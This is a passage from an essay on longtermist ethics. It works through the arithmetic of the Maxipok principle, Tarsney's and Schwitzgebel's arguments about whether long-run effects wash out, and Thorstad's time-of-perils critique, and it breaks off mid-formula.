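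On all five, the best outcomes are no better if value has a reasonably low ceiling than if it has no ceiling. Objective moral truths would not guarantee that people converge on the best society, because the dictator could ignore them as easily as any other truth. This counts against the view that people will converge if there are such truths, and that much less is at stake if there aren't.

The extremity of the best, the view that the best uses of resources are far better than ordinary ones, is harder to dismiss, because two of the five methods do give it higher stakes. The paper argues that these methods lead to absurd results. Suppose you give 50% credence to the view that the best uses are ten times better than ordinary ones, 5% to a thousand times, 0.5% to a hundred thousand times and 0.05% to ten billion times. If ordinary uses are worth 1 on every view, these possibilities add 5, 50,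 500 and 5 million to the expected value of the best uses. More extreme views add even more, and the total has no limit. The most extreme theory you can think of would always dominate, unless your credence fell much faster than seems reasonable as the theories became more extreme.

This is a good reason to distrust the two methods, although it does not prove them wrong. Bostrom's argument from the size of the future has a similar structure, since the most populous scenarios supply most of the expected lives even if they are unlikely. But physics limits how many people a galaxy can support, whereas there is no obvious limit on how extreme a moral theory can be.

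### How much better could survival be?

If Dichotomy is false, we also need to know how much K could be improved. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that the chance we avoid a near-total loss of value this century is above 80%. If we do avoid it, he expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible future, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He considers the 80% figure widely accepted and cites surveys and forecasts. The 10% figure is a philosophical judgement that surveys could not confirm, and he defends it with Fin Moorhouse.

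Taking 80% and 10% as exact, and counting the best feasible future as 1,

Removing all risk of catastrophe gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

Making survival as good as possible gains 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Perfecting survival would therefore do 36 times as much good as removing the risk. Raising the expected quality of survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk. If the chance of survival were 95% and its expected quality 5%, the ratio would rise to 361. But if the chance of survival were 80% and its expected quality already 90%, removing the risk would gain 0.18 and perfecting survival only 0.08.

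These figures measure how much there is to gain, not how easily anyone could gain it. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He also notes that worlds that come close to destroying themselves are probably badly coordinated, so the futures we save may be worse than average, which would further lower the value of preventing catastrophes.

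An average of 10% is also consistent with two very different situations. Every surviving civilisation might achieve about 10% of what is possible, or one in ten might achieve nearly everything and the rest nearly nothing. In the second situation Dichotomy is true, and the failures are existential catastrophes even though people survive, because those civilisations have permanently lost almost all of their potential. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is then 8% instead of 80%, and according to Maxipok, we should try to raise it. So one could believe that civilisation will probably fall far short of its potential even if it survives, and still accept Maxipok, if the civilisations that fall short achieve almost nothing.

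The strong world government described earlier is a case where the disappointment is small. It would make the future only 5% worse, but that loss outweighs the 1% risk of extinction it removes.

A government that removed a one-time 1% risk of extinction would be worth having only if it made the future less than 1% worse. If the risk persisted, even a government that made the future 5% worse could be the better choice. For example, if terrorists had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of the next six centuries, and nearly all of the future's value came later, then going without the government would preserve about 94% of that value in expectation, while having it would preserve 95%.

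### When survival could be worse than extinction

So far we have assumed that extinction is the worst outcome or close to it. If some futures contain more suffering than happiness, those futures are worse than extinction, and preventing extinction can make things worse.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, and that survival has a 90% chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 10% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −1,000. Survival is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 on average, so preventing extinction without changing these odds would do harm in expectation. If we could cut the chance of the terrible future to 5%, survival would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, and preventing extinction would do good in expectation.

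Maxipok treats a permanent future of suffering as an existential catastrophe, so it does not require saving lives regardless of the consequences. But because it assigns no value to making a catastrophe less bad, it assigns none to replacing a future of suffering with extinction.

The problem is worst for those who think there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that about 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system is close to the upper limit, filling all the others with happy people adds almost nothing, but filling them with suffering makes the future about 10^22 times worse than one such system would. Even a one in 10^22 chance of that outcome could then make the expected value of survival negative. Someone who adopted the upper limit to defend Maxipok might therefore have a reason to promote extinction.

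If goodness and badness are both unlimited, whether survival is good in expectation depends on the odds. MacAskill estimates in unpublished work that suffering deserves about four to ten times as much weight as happiness, once we allow for uncertainty between moral theories. Suppose every future in which we survive contains either a vast amount of happiness or an equally vast amount of suffering. Survival is then bad in expectation if the chance of suffering is above 20% with a weight of four, or above about 9% with a weight of ten. MacAskill expects people to miss opportunities for happiness more often than they create suffering. He suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

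One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* thought that vast numbers of bad lives were very unlikely, because people whose lives were not worth living could choose to end them. He made an exception for suffering deliberately inflicted as a threat. But his argument doesn't apply to farmed animals, because they don't have that choice.

### Is Maxipok still a good rule of thumb?

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that it makes no sense to call Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic and we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. He says that MacAskill and Assadi attack an unusually strong version of Maxipok, which forces them to attribute to it an unusually strong version of Dichotomy. They show that Maxipok would miss some acts, but not that people who looked for those acts would do better than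 people who followed Maxipok.

He finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. In most cases where a lasting change makes the best futures impossible, he thinks, what remains is less than 10% as good as what we could have had, so the change is itself an existential catastrophe. This version allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a good civilisation and a worthless one. Maxipok could still be right often enough to be useful.

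Simple rules also help people cooperate. Another reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should govern it.

These replies have some force, and Bostrom did call Maxipok a rule of thumb from the start. But in the abstract of the same 2013 paper, he makes a stronger claim, calling existential risk reduction a "strongly action-guiding principle" for utilitarians. A rule can't strongly guide action in cases where it may well be wrong, and the world government example shows that some of those cases could be very important. Bostrom accepts that if likely futures vary continuously in value, we need a more complicated calculation.

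### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long run should work on "grand challenges". A grand challenge is an event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. If P is 0.8, this means changing P by at least 0.0008, K by at least 0.1%, or some combination of the two.

Preventing an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over AI could therefore qualify, but so could decisions about the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems. MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying irreversible decisions where possible, for example by giving major treaties expiry dates and temporarily banning claims on resources in space. They also want wide moral discussion before anything becomes permanent, and power over advanced AI spread among several countries and companies.

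The proposal keeps much of the original simplicity. An agent can still neglect ordinary benefits and ignore any event too small to pass the threshold. She could also sort possible futures into five groups, such as terrible, extinct, mediocre, good and nearly ideal, rather than list every one. To compare two acts, she would then need four differences in probability and three relative values, which makes seven numbers instead of the one she needed with two groups.

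She can use the threshold to identify which events deserve attention, but not to decide what to do about them. Two people might agree that the rights of digital minds are a grand challenge and still disagree about whether a proposed law would raise or lower K. Better forecasts could settle some of this, but the two people would also have to agree about which lives are good and how much suffering a given amount of happiness can outweigh. Even two utilitarians who disagreed about those questions could work through the same seven numbers and reach opposite conclusions.

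## Do the effects of a choice fade before they count?

Sorting possible futures into a few groups makes acts easier to compare, but an act's effect also has to last. If a parliament passes a good law and repeals it forty years later, the law has done forty years of good, however many centuries follow. An act's expected effect washes out if it fades over time until it is negligible. Whether this happens depends on whether our influence on the future decays faster than the stakes grow.

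Suppose each century the population doubles and the chance that an act still makes a difference falls by two thirds. The act's expected effect then shrinks by a third each century, and all later centuries together count for only twice as much as the first. If the chance fell by only a third, the expected effect would grow by a third each century, and the first century would soon be a small part of the total.

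Harris's *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes two reasons our influence can decay. The effects may not persist, or they may persist in ways that nobody can predict. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models an altruist whose forecasts get noisier the further ahead she looks. Suppose long-term projects typically do about 100 units of good or harm, averaging zero, and she forecasts that one project will do 100 units of good. If her forecast errors follow a bell curve and are typically about 100 units, she should expect 50 units of good. If the errors are typically 1,000 units, she should expect only about 1.

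### A health programme against a safer future

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* is the most detailed attempt to work out whether the effects of a choice fade before they count. He accepts utilitarianism, precise probabilities and the maximising of expected value for the sake of argument, then mostly chooses empirical assumptions that are unfavourable to long-term work.

A philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on preventing existential catastrophes (option L), for instance through research on pandemics. Tarsney estimates that the public health spending would save about 333 lives at $3,000 each, which is 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) at 30 years of healthy life per person. For option L, Tarsney counts only the benefits more than a thousand years from now.

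To estimate how much L would raise the chance that civilisation survives the first thousand years, he imagines that all of humanity works on nothing else for that long. He thinks this would surely raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. Humanity would put in about 10^16 hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of them. If every hour helps equally, L raises the chance of survival by

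p = 0.01 × 20,000 / 10^16 = 2 × 10^−14

This estimate is probably far too low, because the first hours spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the last. Other estimates that Tarsney cites imply values up to 10^−7.

After the thousand years, unrelated events can cancel what the philanthropist achieved. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation she helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place, after which our survival would make no difference. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant rate of r per year. The probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so r works just like a discount rate.

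In the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and each year is as good as the present one. The expected value of L is

EV(L) = p × v_e × ∫ e^(−rt) dt = p × v_e × (1 − e^(−r × t_f)) / r

where the integral runs from 0 to t_f. Here v_e is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, which Tarsney puts at 6 billion QALYs, and t_f is the time when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about 500 million years from now. Multiplying p by v_e gives 0.00012 QALYs a year. At that pace, L needs about 83 million years to match the health programme. It therefore has the higher expected value only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it by itself.

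But the threshold depends heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If p were 10^−10 and civilisation on Earth became a hundred times as valuable as it is now, L would be the better choice whenever r was below about 0.006.

### What changes if humanity settles space

In the cubic-growth model, settlers leave Earth a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, and so does the number of stars, as long as the stars are evenly spread. The expected value of L becomes

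EV(L) = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt

where s is the speed of settlement, n(st) is the number of stars within the distance that settlers have covered by time t, and v_s is the value of one settled star per year. Tarsney sets v_s at 300 million QALYs, which corresponds to 300 million people living happy lives. The integral now runs until the last stars burn out in 10^14 years, but this limit hardly matters.

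He uses a density of 2.2 × 10^−5 stars per cubic light year within 130,000 light years of Earth, a sphere that contains the Milky Way, and 2.9 × 10^−10 beyond it. While settlers remain inside that sphere, they have reached about 9.2 × 10^−8 × t³ stars after t years. After 10,000 years they have reached 92,000 stars, together worth about 4,600 times as much as the Earth.

Any exponential decay eventually beats growth of this kind, but a great deal can happen first. The integral of t³ × e^(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴, so if r is low enough for space to matter but high enough that the Milky Way provides nearly all the value,

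EV(L) ≈ p × v_s × 9.2 × 10^−8 × 6/r⁴

Setting this equal to 10,000 QALYs gives r = 0.000135, Tarsney's reported threshold. That is one cancelling event every 7,400 years, a much easier condition to meet than one every 83 million years. Because of the fourth power, a rate ten times lower makes L ten thousand times more valuable. The table shows L's value as a multiple of the health programme's, based on Tarsney's results.

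| Cancelling events per year (r) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The second row corresponds to a risk of about 1% per century. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably below his threshold for the space model, but doesn't think this is obvious. He also points out that the benefits need not stretch over billions of years. With r at 0.00001, 99% of L's value comes within about a million years.

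### Averaging over the rate

Nobody knows r, and it would be a mistake to put an average rate into the formula. If r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, an effect has almost no chance of surviving a thousand years at the higher rate and a 90% chance at the lower one, so its overall chance is about 45%. The average rate, 0.00505, would give 0.6%. The longer the period, the more the overall chance depends on the low rates, because they account for nearly all the cases in which the effect survives.

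For this reason, Tarsney needs only a little credence in favourable assumptions. He gives a 0.1% probability to space settlement and, if it happens, a 0.1% probability to a rate of one in a million or lower. Otherwise he assumes the pessimistic values. L then has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programme. If he adds a 1% chance that settlers travel at at least 0.8 times the speed of light, and a one-in-a-million chance that they surround each star with computers running enormous numbers of happy minds, the ratio rises to at least 160 billion.

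Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give these possibilities less credence. One reviewer of his paper disagreed and suggested that the last two might deserve probabilities as low as 10^−1000. Even on Tarsney's own numbers, L's advantage comes almost entirely from cases with a combined probability of one in a million or much less. Whether such cases should decide a choice is a separate question of decision theory.

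### The missing thousand years and the missing suffering

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry criticised an earlier draft of the paper in 2022. Their invented sceptic, Sandy, is astonished that nothing in the model can cancel L's effect for the first thousand years. They note that political and economic forecasts do little better than chance after five or ten years, and that Tarsney found no data on forecasts more than a century ahead.

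The model technically allows for fading in the first thousand years, because p is the change in the probability of survival at the end of that period. But Tarsney derives p from a thought experiment in which humanity spends a millennium on the problem and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas the philanthropist has to choose now.

If we add the missing decay by assuming that cancelling events occur at 1% a year throughout the first millennium, L is worth about 22,000 times less. But the threshold in the space model falls only about twelvefold, to 0.000011, because of the fourth power. So the omission matters less than Sandy might expect if humanity settles space. If humanity stays on Earth, the added decay makes L far worse than the health programme, because without it L is only six times as good even at a rate of zero.

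The second criticism is of how Tarsney averages over possible futures. He includes a small chance that settled stars will be extremely valuable, and assumes that in all other cases their value is at least zero on average. Friedman and her co-authors reply that settlers might take factory farming with them, or fill their computers with minds that suffer. If a terrible version of the computer scenario is as bad as the good version is good, and equally likely, the two cancel. If the terrible version is half as likely as the good one, half the expected value remains, which is still tens of billions of times the health programme's. If the terrible version is more likely than the good one, saving civilisation does harm in expectation.

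Friedman and colleagues don't think this overturns Tarsney's result, but they want the bad cases included in the calculation. Tarsney himself worries that an interstellar civilisation might last for a very long time while drifting between good and bad institutions, so that its survival would be worth about nothing on average. He thinks this is unlikely because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly.

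They also point out in a footnote that effects can fade gradually, without any single event cancelling them. If someone teaches a generation of leaders how to defuse a nuclear crisis, the next generation may forget. This has the same effect in the formula as a high r, since steady forgetting also follows an exponential curve. But if the lesson prevents a war before it is forgotten, the survivors and their descendants no longer depend on anyone remembering it.

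### Can infinitely many effects drown out the finite ones?

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that we should give no weight to the effects our acts have a billion or more years from now. The first of his three arguments concerns infinity.

If you raise your hand, you disturb some particles, which disturb others, and so on. On a natural reading of current physics, the universe will never end, and random fluctuations will occasionally produce new galaxies long after the present stars have died. In one of those galaxies, your gesture will help determine which photon strikes an astronomer's detector and which gives a diplomat cancer. Given infinite time, nearly every act has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

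The nearby effects of giving a million dollars to an effective charity have some value m, and those of using the money to burn down a neighbour's house have some value n. The totals are m + ∞ − ∞ and n + ∞ − ∞, and neither is defined. Giving the physics behind the infinite terms a probability of only 0.1% doesn't help, because the expected value of the gift is then 0.999 × m + 0.001 × (∞ − ∞), which is still undefined.

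Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, reply that we can compare the acts without adding up either total. For each place where something valuable could happen, and each amount of value v that it could have, take the difference that the choice makes to the probability. Then add up

Σ v × [p(this place has value v | a) − p(this place has value v | a′)]

over all places and all values. If the sum comes out above zero whatever the order of the terms, a is better. This extends the point that a branch with the same probability under both acts drops out of the comparison. Imagine that a distant person will be happy if a coin lands heads and you give to charity, or if it lands tails and you burn the house. Your choice affects whether she is happy, but her chance is one half either way, so she contributes nothing to the sum.

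The same is true of the inhabitants of those remote galaxies. Raising your hand may determine which of them exist, but you have no evidence that any of them is more likely to exist if you raise it than if you don't. You can therefore leave them all out of the comparison and consider only the finite part of the universe whose prospects you can predictably change.

Schwitzgebel considers the proposal and doubts that it fully succeeds. Some places might have infinite or undefined values, which would make the subtraction meaningless, and some choices, such as whether to send a light signal towards the north or the south of the galaxy, might change expectations without limit. He also objects that ignoring the remotest future because we are ignorant about it looks like the time discounting that longtermists reject. I don't think that last objection applies here, because the sum gives a remote person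 the same weight as a neighbour and leaves her out only when her prospects are the same under both acts.

Tarsney and Wilkinson admit exceptions. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or build computers that perform infinitely many operations in a finite time and simulate infinitely many people. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive would then make it more likely that infinitely many people will exist. If all of them would have good lives, the sum is infinite and positive, and survival takes priority over every finite good. If infinitely many would have good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the sum depends on the order in which the lives are added, and the acts may be incomparable. The same problem can arise if our choice determines which people would be in the infinite population, or whether they would live on equal or very unequal terms.

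The exceptions are troubling because they concern survival, which is what the far-future comparison is supposed to be about. But caring only about the near future doesn't avoid them if we still add up all consequences equally. If undefined sums prevent us from ranking two policies on extinction, they also prevent us from ranking the charity above the arson whenever either act slightly changes the chance of an infinite future.

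### Dolphins and nuclear war

In his second argument, Schwitzgebel sets infinity aside and claims that we are clueless about what would be good for the world in a billion years. He supports this with two deliberately outrageous stories.

In the first, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and to ruin the planet in the process. Let a year of the Earth with humans and other thriving species be worth X, a year with only the other species X/100, and a year on a ruined planet X/200. If we carry on, the next billion years are worth

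10^4 × X + 10^9 × X/200 ≈ 5 million × X

If we stop having children and leave the planet to the dolphins, they are worth 10^9 × X/100 = 10 million × X, twice as much.

In the second story, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but it frightens any survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of lasting that long is 13.3% without the war (0.98^100) and 14.0% with it (0.95 × 0.981^100).

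Schwitzgebel thinks such stories are about as plausible as the longtermists' own, so he recommends suspending judgement, not extinction or war. In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), Chappell had already answered a blog post by Schwitzgebel that made a similar suggestion about nuclear war. Chappell finds it far-fetched that roving bands in a nuclear winter would grow wiser, given how little governments had invested in preventing the next pandemic after two years of the last one. He argues that more knowledge and wealth make the long-run future better by default, and that anyone who says otherwise needs a special explanation. Schwitzgebel replied that he has one, because our greater powers make the twenty-first century more dangerous than the seventeenth. Chappell accepted this for particular technologies but not for development in general.

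The stories' conclusions are also easy to overturn. The war does more good than harm only if the survivors stay frightened for about 5,000 years, nearly as long as writing has existed. If they relax after a thousand, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is 12.7%, lower than without the war. Similarly, a chance of about 0.5% that humans flourish for the whole billion years is enough to make carrying on better than leaving the planet to the dolphins.

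Schwitzgebel anticipates the second point and answers that a gentler species, perhaps descended from dolphins or bonobos, might last longer than we would and live just as well. That leaves specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which is complex cluelessness again. This gives his argument some force against confident claims about year one billion. But when the stakes are so high, even a slight difference in the probabilities would matter a lot, so he has to claim that we should treat the reasons as exactly balanced or give them no weight. An inconclusive debate doesn't establish either claim.

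### How small is the chance of mattering in a billion years?

The third argument is that even if we can tell good acts from bad ones, their billion-year effects are negligible. For your donation to benefit people that far ahead, a very long chain of events has to stay unbroken. If it has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, the chance that it survives ten million centuries is less than one in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel compares this with voting. In an election with ten million voters, you have roughly a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote, and he finds it unbelievable that your influence over a billion years could be nearly as great.

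He also tries more generous numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that surviving the next 10,000 years almost eliminates existential risk, and that the chain then has only a 1% chance of breaking in each million years. The chance that it lasts a billion years is about 0.01 × 0.99^1000, or 4 in 10 million. He concludes that hardly any act could have even a one in a trillion chance of leading to a trillion more good lives.

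Tarsney's numbers suggest a different conclusion. If settlers fill the Milky Way and go no further, its 200 billion stars are worth 6 × 10^19 QALYs a year. Multiplying by p and by Schwitzgebel's 4 in 10 million leaves about half a QALY a year at year one billion. The chain would last another 100 million years on average, so L's effects after year one billion come to about 50 million QALYs, the equivalent of 5,000 health programmes.

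But if the chain has a 3% chance of breaking every million years instead of 1%, the same calculation gives 0.02 QALYs, or about eight days of healthy life. Tripling a rate that nobody can measure therefore makes an overwhelming consideration negligible. Schwitzgebel is right that small risks compound greatly, but he hasn't shown that they compound enough to make the long-run effects negligible. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would still expect about 2,500 health programmes' worth of good, almost all of it from the lower rate.

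Effects that wash out by year one billion can still matter enormously before then, as in the third row of the table. Schwitzgebel puts his cut-off somewhere between a thousand and a billion years, and he supports much of what longtermists recommend because of its likely effects over the next few centuries.

He gives a further reason for ignoring the remotest future in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024). Suppose you have weighed two acts on ordinary evidence and then consult a horoscope. The horoscope makes a difference only if it changes your mind, and then it has probably misled you. He thinks billion-year forecasts are only slightly better than horoscopes, and that people who make them will find it hard to give them the tiny weight they deserve. This is sensible advice when two acts differ only in their speculative effects, but the argument assumes that those effects are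 tiny, so it can't be used to show that they are.

### What could resist fading

A lasting difference is easy to make if it doesn't have to be important. Tarsney points out that if you bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it will probably still be there in a million years, and it wouldn't have been there without you. An important difference is harder to maintain, because other people usually care about it too. Some will try to undo it, and others would have brought it about anyway.

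Suppose campaigners win a reform that their opponents have a 1% chance each year of repealing. If the campaign had failed, someone else would have had a 2% chance each year of winning the same reform. Adding the two rates gives an r of about 0.03, so the campaign makes a difference for about 33 years on average. For this reason, Tarsney expects reforms of institutions and values to have a higher r than the prevention of extinction.

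A choice's effect on values might still last even if nobody fixes those values in place. If a society's moral standards drift at random, with steps up and down equally likely, and the society is one step ahead today, its expected lead at every later date is also one step. But if something pulls standards back towards their usual level, closing a tenth of the gap in each period, only about 0.5% of the lead remains after fifty periods.

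Extinction is the clearest candidate for a lasting effect because nobody would be left to reverse it. If humanity died out, only a new intelligent species or visitors from elsewhere could take its place, and Tarsney thinks we can safely assume that the chance of this is no more than one in a million per year. Schwitzgebel thinks another species might do better than we would. But he concedes that if we could obliterate the whole planet, including dolphins and any other species that might replace us, we would have a good chance of making the billion-year future much worse.

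Extinction is permanent, but the effects of preventing it last only as long as humanity then survives. A civilisation that escapes one catastrophe and then faces a 1% risk of extinction every century can expect to last about 10,000 more years. On Tarsney's cautious assumptions, that is long enough to make L better than the health programme if humanity settles space, but far too short if it stays on Earth. Preventing extinction therefore does the most good if later risks are very low, as they would be if we live in a time of perils. Better values or institutions would need to be locked in, because later generations could otherwise reverse them.

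## Would a singularity settle the long-run future?

A time of perils is a period of high existential risk, followed by lasting safety for those who survive it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that preventing a catastrophe is usually worth less the greater the danger, unless the danger will soon pass. He works with expected value and counts future lives, as longtermists do, so he disagrees with them about arithmetic and facts.

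### The value of one safer century

Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction in each century is r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% the future is worth four centuries, and with a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose an act cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. It raises our chance of getting through the century by f × r. Getting through secures this century and everything expected after it, which is worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The act therefore gains

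f × r × v/r = fv

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. If r is higher, there is more risk to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting the risk by a tenth gains 0.1v whether it was 20% or 2%, and removing all of it gains only v, the value of one century. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but an act that removes a trillionth of the risk gains only a trillionth of that value. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

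If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, higher risk makes prevention less valuable. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%.

Later centuries may be better than this one. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 4.5v. If it is worth n³ times as much, as it might be if settlers spread through space in every direction, the cut gains 60.5v. With the same cubic growth but a risk of only 0.2%, cutting the risk by a tenth gains 75 million v, so growth adds enormous value only when humanity is likely to survive long enough to benefit.

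Reducing the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much, and it would be hard for any act to do. If the risk per century, r, is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in all centuries gains about 0.56v, where v is the value of one century, and cutting it by nine tenths gains 45v.

### If the danger passes

Things change if the risk is r this century and falls to a much lower level, s, for good. Getting through this century is then worth v + v(1 − s)/s = v/s, so the gain is

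f × r × v/s

With r = 20%, f = 0.1 and s = 0.01%, this is 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v, two thousand times as much as before. The act and this century's risk are unchanged, so all the extra value comes from what happens after the danger has passed.

If the danger lasts N centuries, people have to survive the others too, and the gain becomes

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term cannot exceed fv. The second shrinks by a fifth with every extra century of 20% risk. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The one-century column follows from the formula, and the others are Thorstad's results.

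| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, so she will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

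So if existential risk is high, reducing it can be vastly more valuable than anything else only when the period of danger is short and almost no risk remains afterwards.

### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists tend to overlook this in their own estimates. For example, Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. This is correct if the cut applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. People alive now can influence the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but they have much less control over the roughly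 ten million centuries after that.

This objection is strong against someone who expects today's risk to continue. But if the risk will soon fall to almost nothing, most of the cumulative risk lies in the near future, when we can do something about it.

The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what it would be worth to spend $250 billion on reducing biological risks by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad adds other dangers, which bring the total risk to 20% per century, and assumes that the spending helps only in this century. It then saves

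10^12 life-years per century × 0.0002 / 0.2 = 1 billion life-years

at $250 each. That is more than the roughly $100 per life-year that he uses as a benchmark for the best global health programmes.

Longtermists also tend to ask how many people a planet or galaxy could support, when they should ask how many will live there. Fertility is falling almost everywhere. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, whereas Bostrom gave 10^16 as a conservative figure.

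Even people who want to settle space may expand slowly. Thorstad supposes that each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to travel the five light years to the next star, which makes expansion twenty times slower than in Tarsney's model. Long-term work then beats the health programme only if the rate of cancelling events is below 0.0000145 a year, rather than 0.000135. This threshold falls only about tenfold because the value of the settled region depends on the cube of the speed and the fourth power of the rate.

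He allows that digital minds might behave differently. A population programmed to value expansion could fill space that human families would leave empty. In that case, the demographic objection would depend on what kind of minds populate the future, which a singularity might determine.

### How likely does a time of perils have to be?

Chappell replies in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that the time of perils doesn't have to be probable. Suppose you are 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% for ever, and give 1% to the view that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains

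0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v = 2.1v

and nearly all of that comes from the view you think is probably wrong. On these numbers, the safe future dominates the calculation if you give it more than about one chance in two thousand. Thorstad's first paper had concluded that the arguments for a time of perils were inconclusive, and an inconclusive argument can easily leave someone with a credence of 1%.

In December 2025 Thorstad answered with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes and assign it 1%. In his "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10^−100. The time of perils is less far-fetched, but the version that longtermists need combines several strong claims. Existential risk must be 10–20% this century, fall by four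 or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stay that low for a million years or more without exception. He doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%.

If you accept the first claim and give each of the other three a one in ten chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the combination has a probability of one in a thousand. It then contributes 0.2v, about twice as much as the constant-risk view, so the gain is 0.3v instead of 2.1v. Thorstad also warns longtermists against making the same move about population, decision theory and every other disputed point, because they lose some of the orders of magnitude they started with each time.

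Chappell replied in a comment that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that he finds carol dystopias far less credible than a time of perils. I think he is right that Thorstad's first paper didn't show that the probability is low enough. But the 1% figure is a claim about the world, and anyone who doesn't already accept it needs a reason to.

Thorstad's list may be too demanding. One of Chappell's readers pointed out that the risk could fall gradually rather than collapse within a few centuries. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, it would be 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after, and so on. Humanity would then have about a 3% chance of lasting ten million centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain roughly 10,000v over that period. With a constant 20% risk, the chance of surviving even a hundred centuries is about two in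 ten billion. A slow decline is more plausible than a sudden one, although it would still have to continue for a very long time.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Anyone who agrees and thinks the risk is high now must accept some chance that it will fall a long way.

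### Why would the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations discover how to destroy themselves before they are wise enough not to, and that those that survive learn to limit what anyone may do. The philosopher Toby Ord hopes that humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. He notes that several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's population. If one of them began to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would care about at most twenty times as many people.

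Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument from economics. In his model, the risk at any time is

risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

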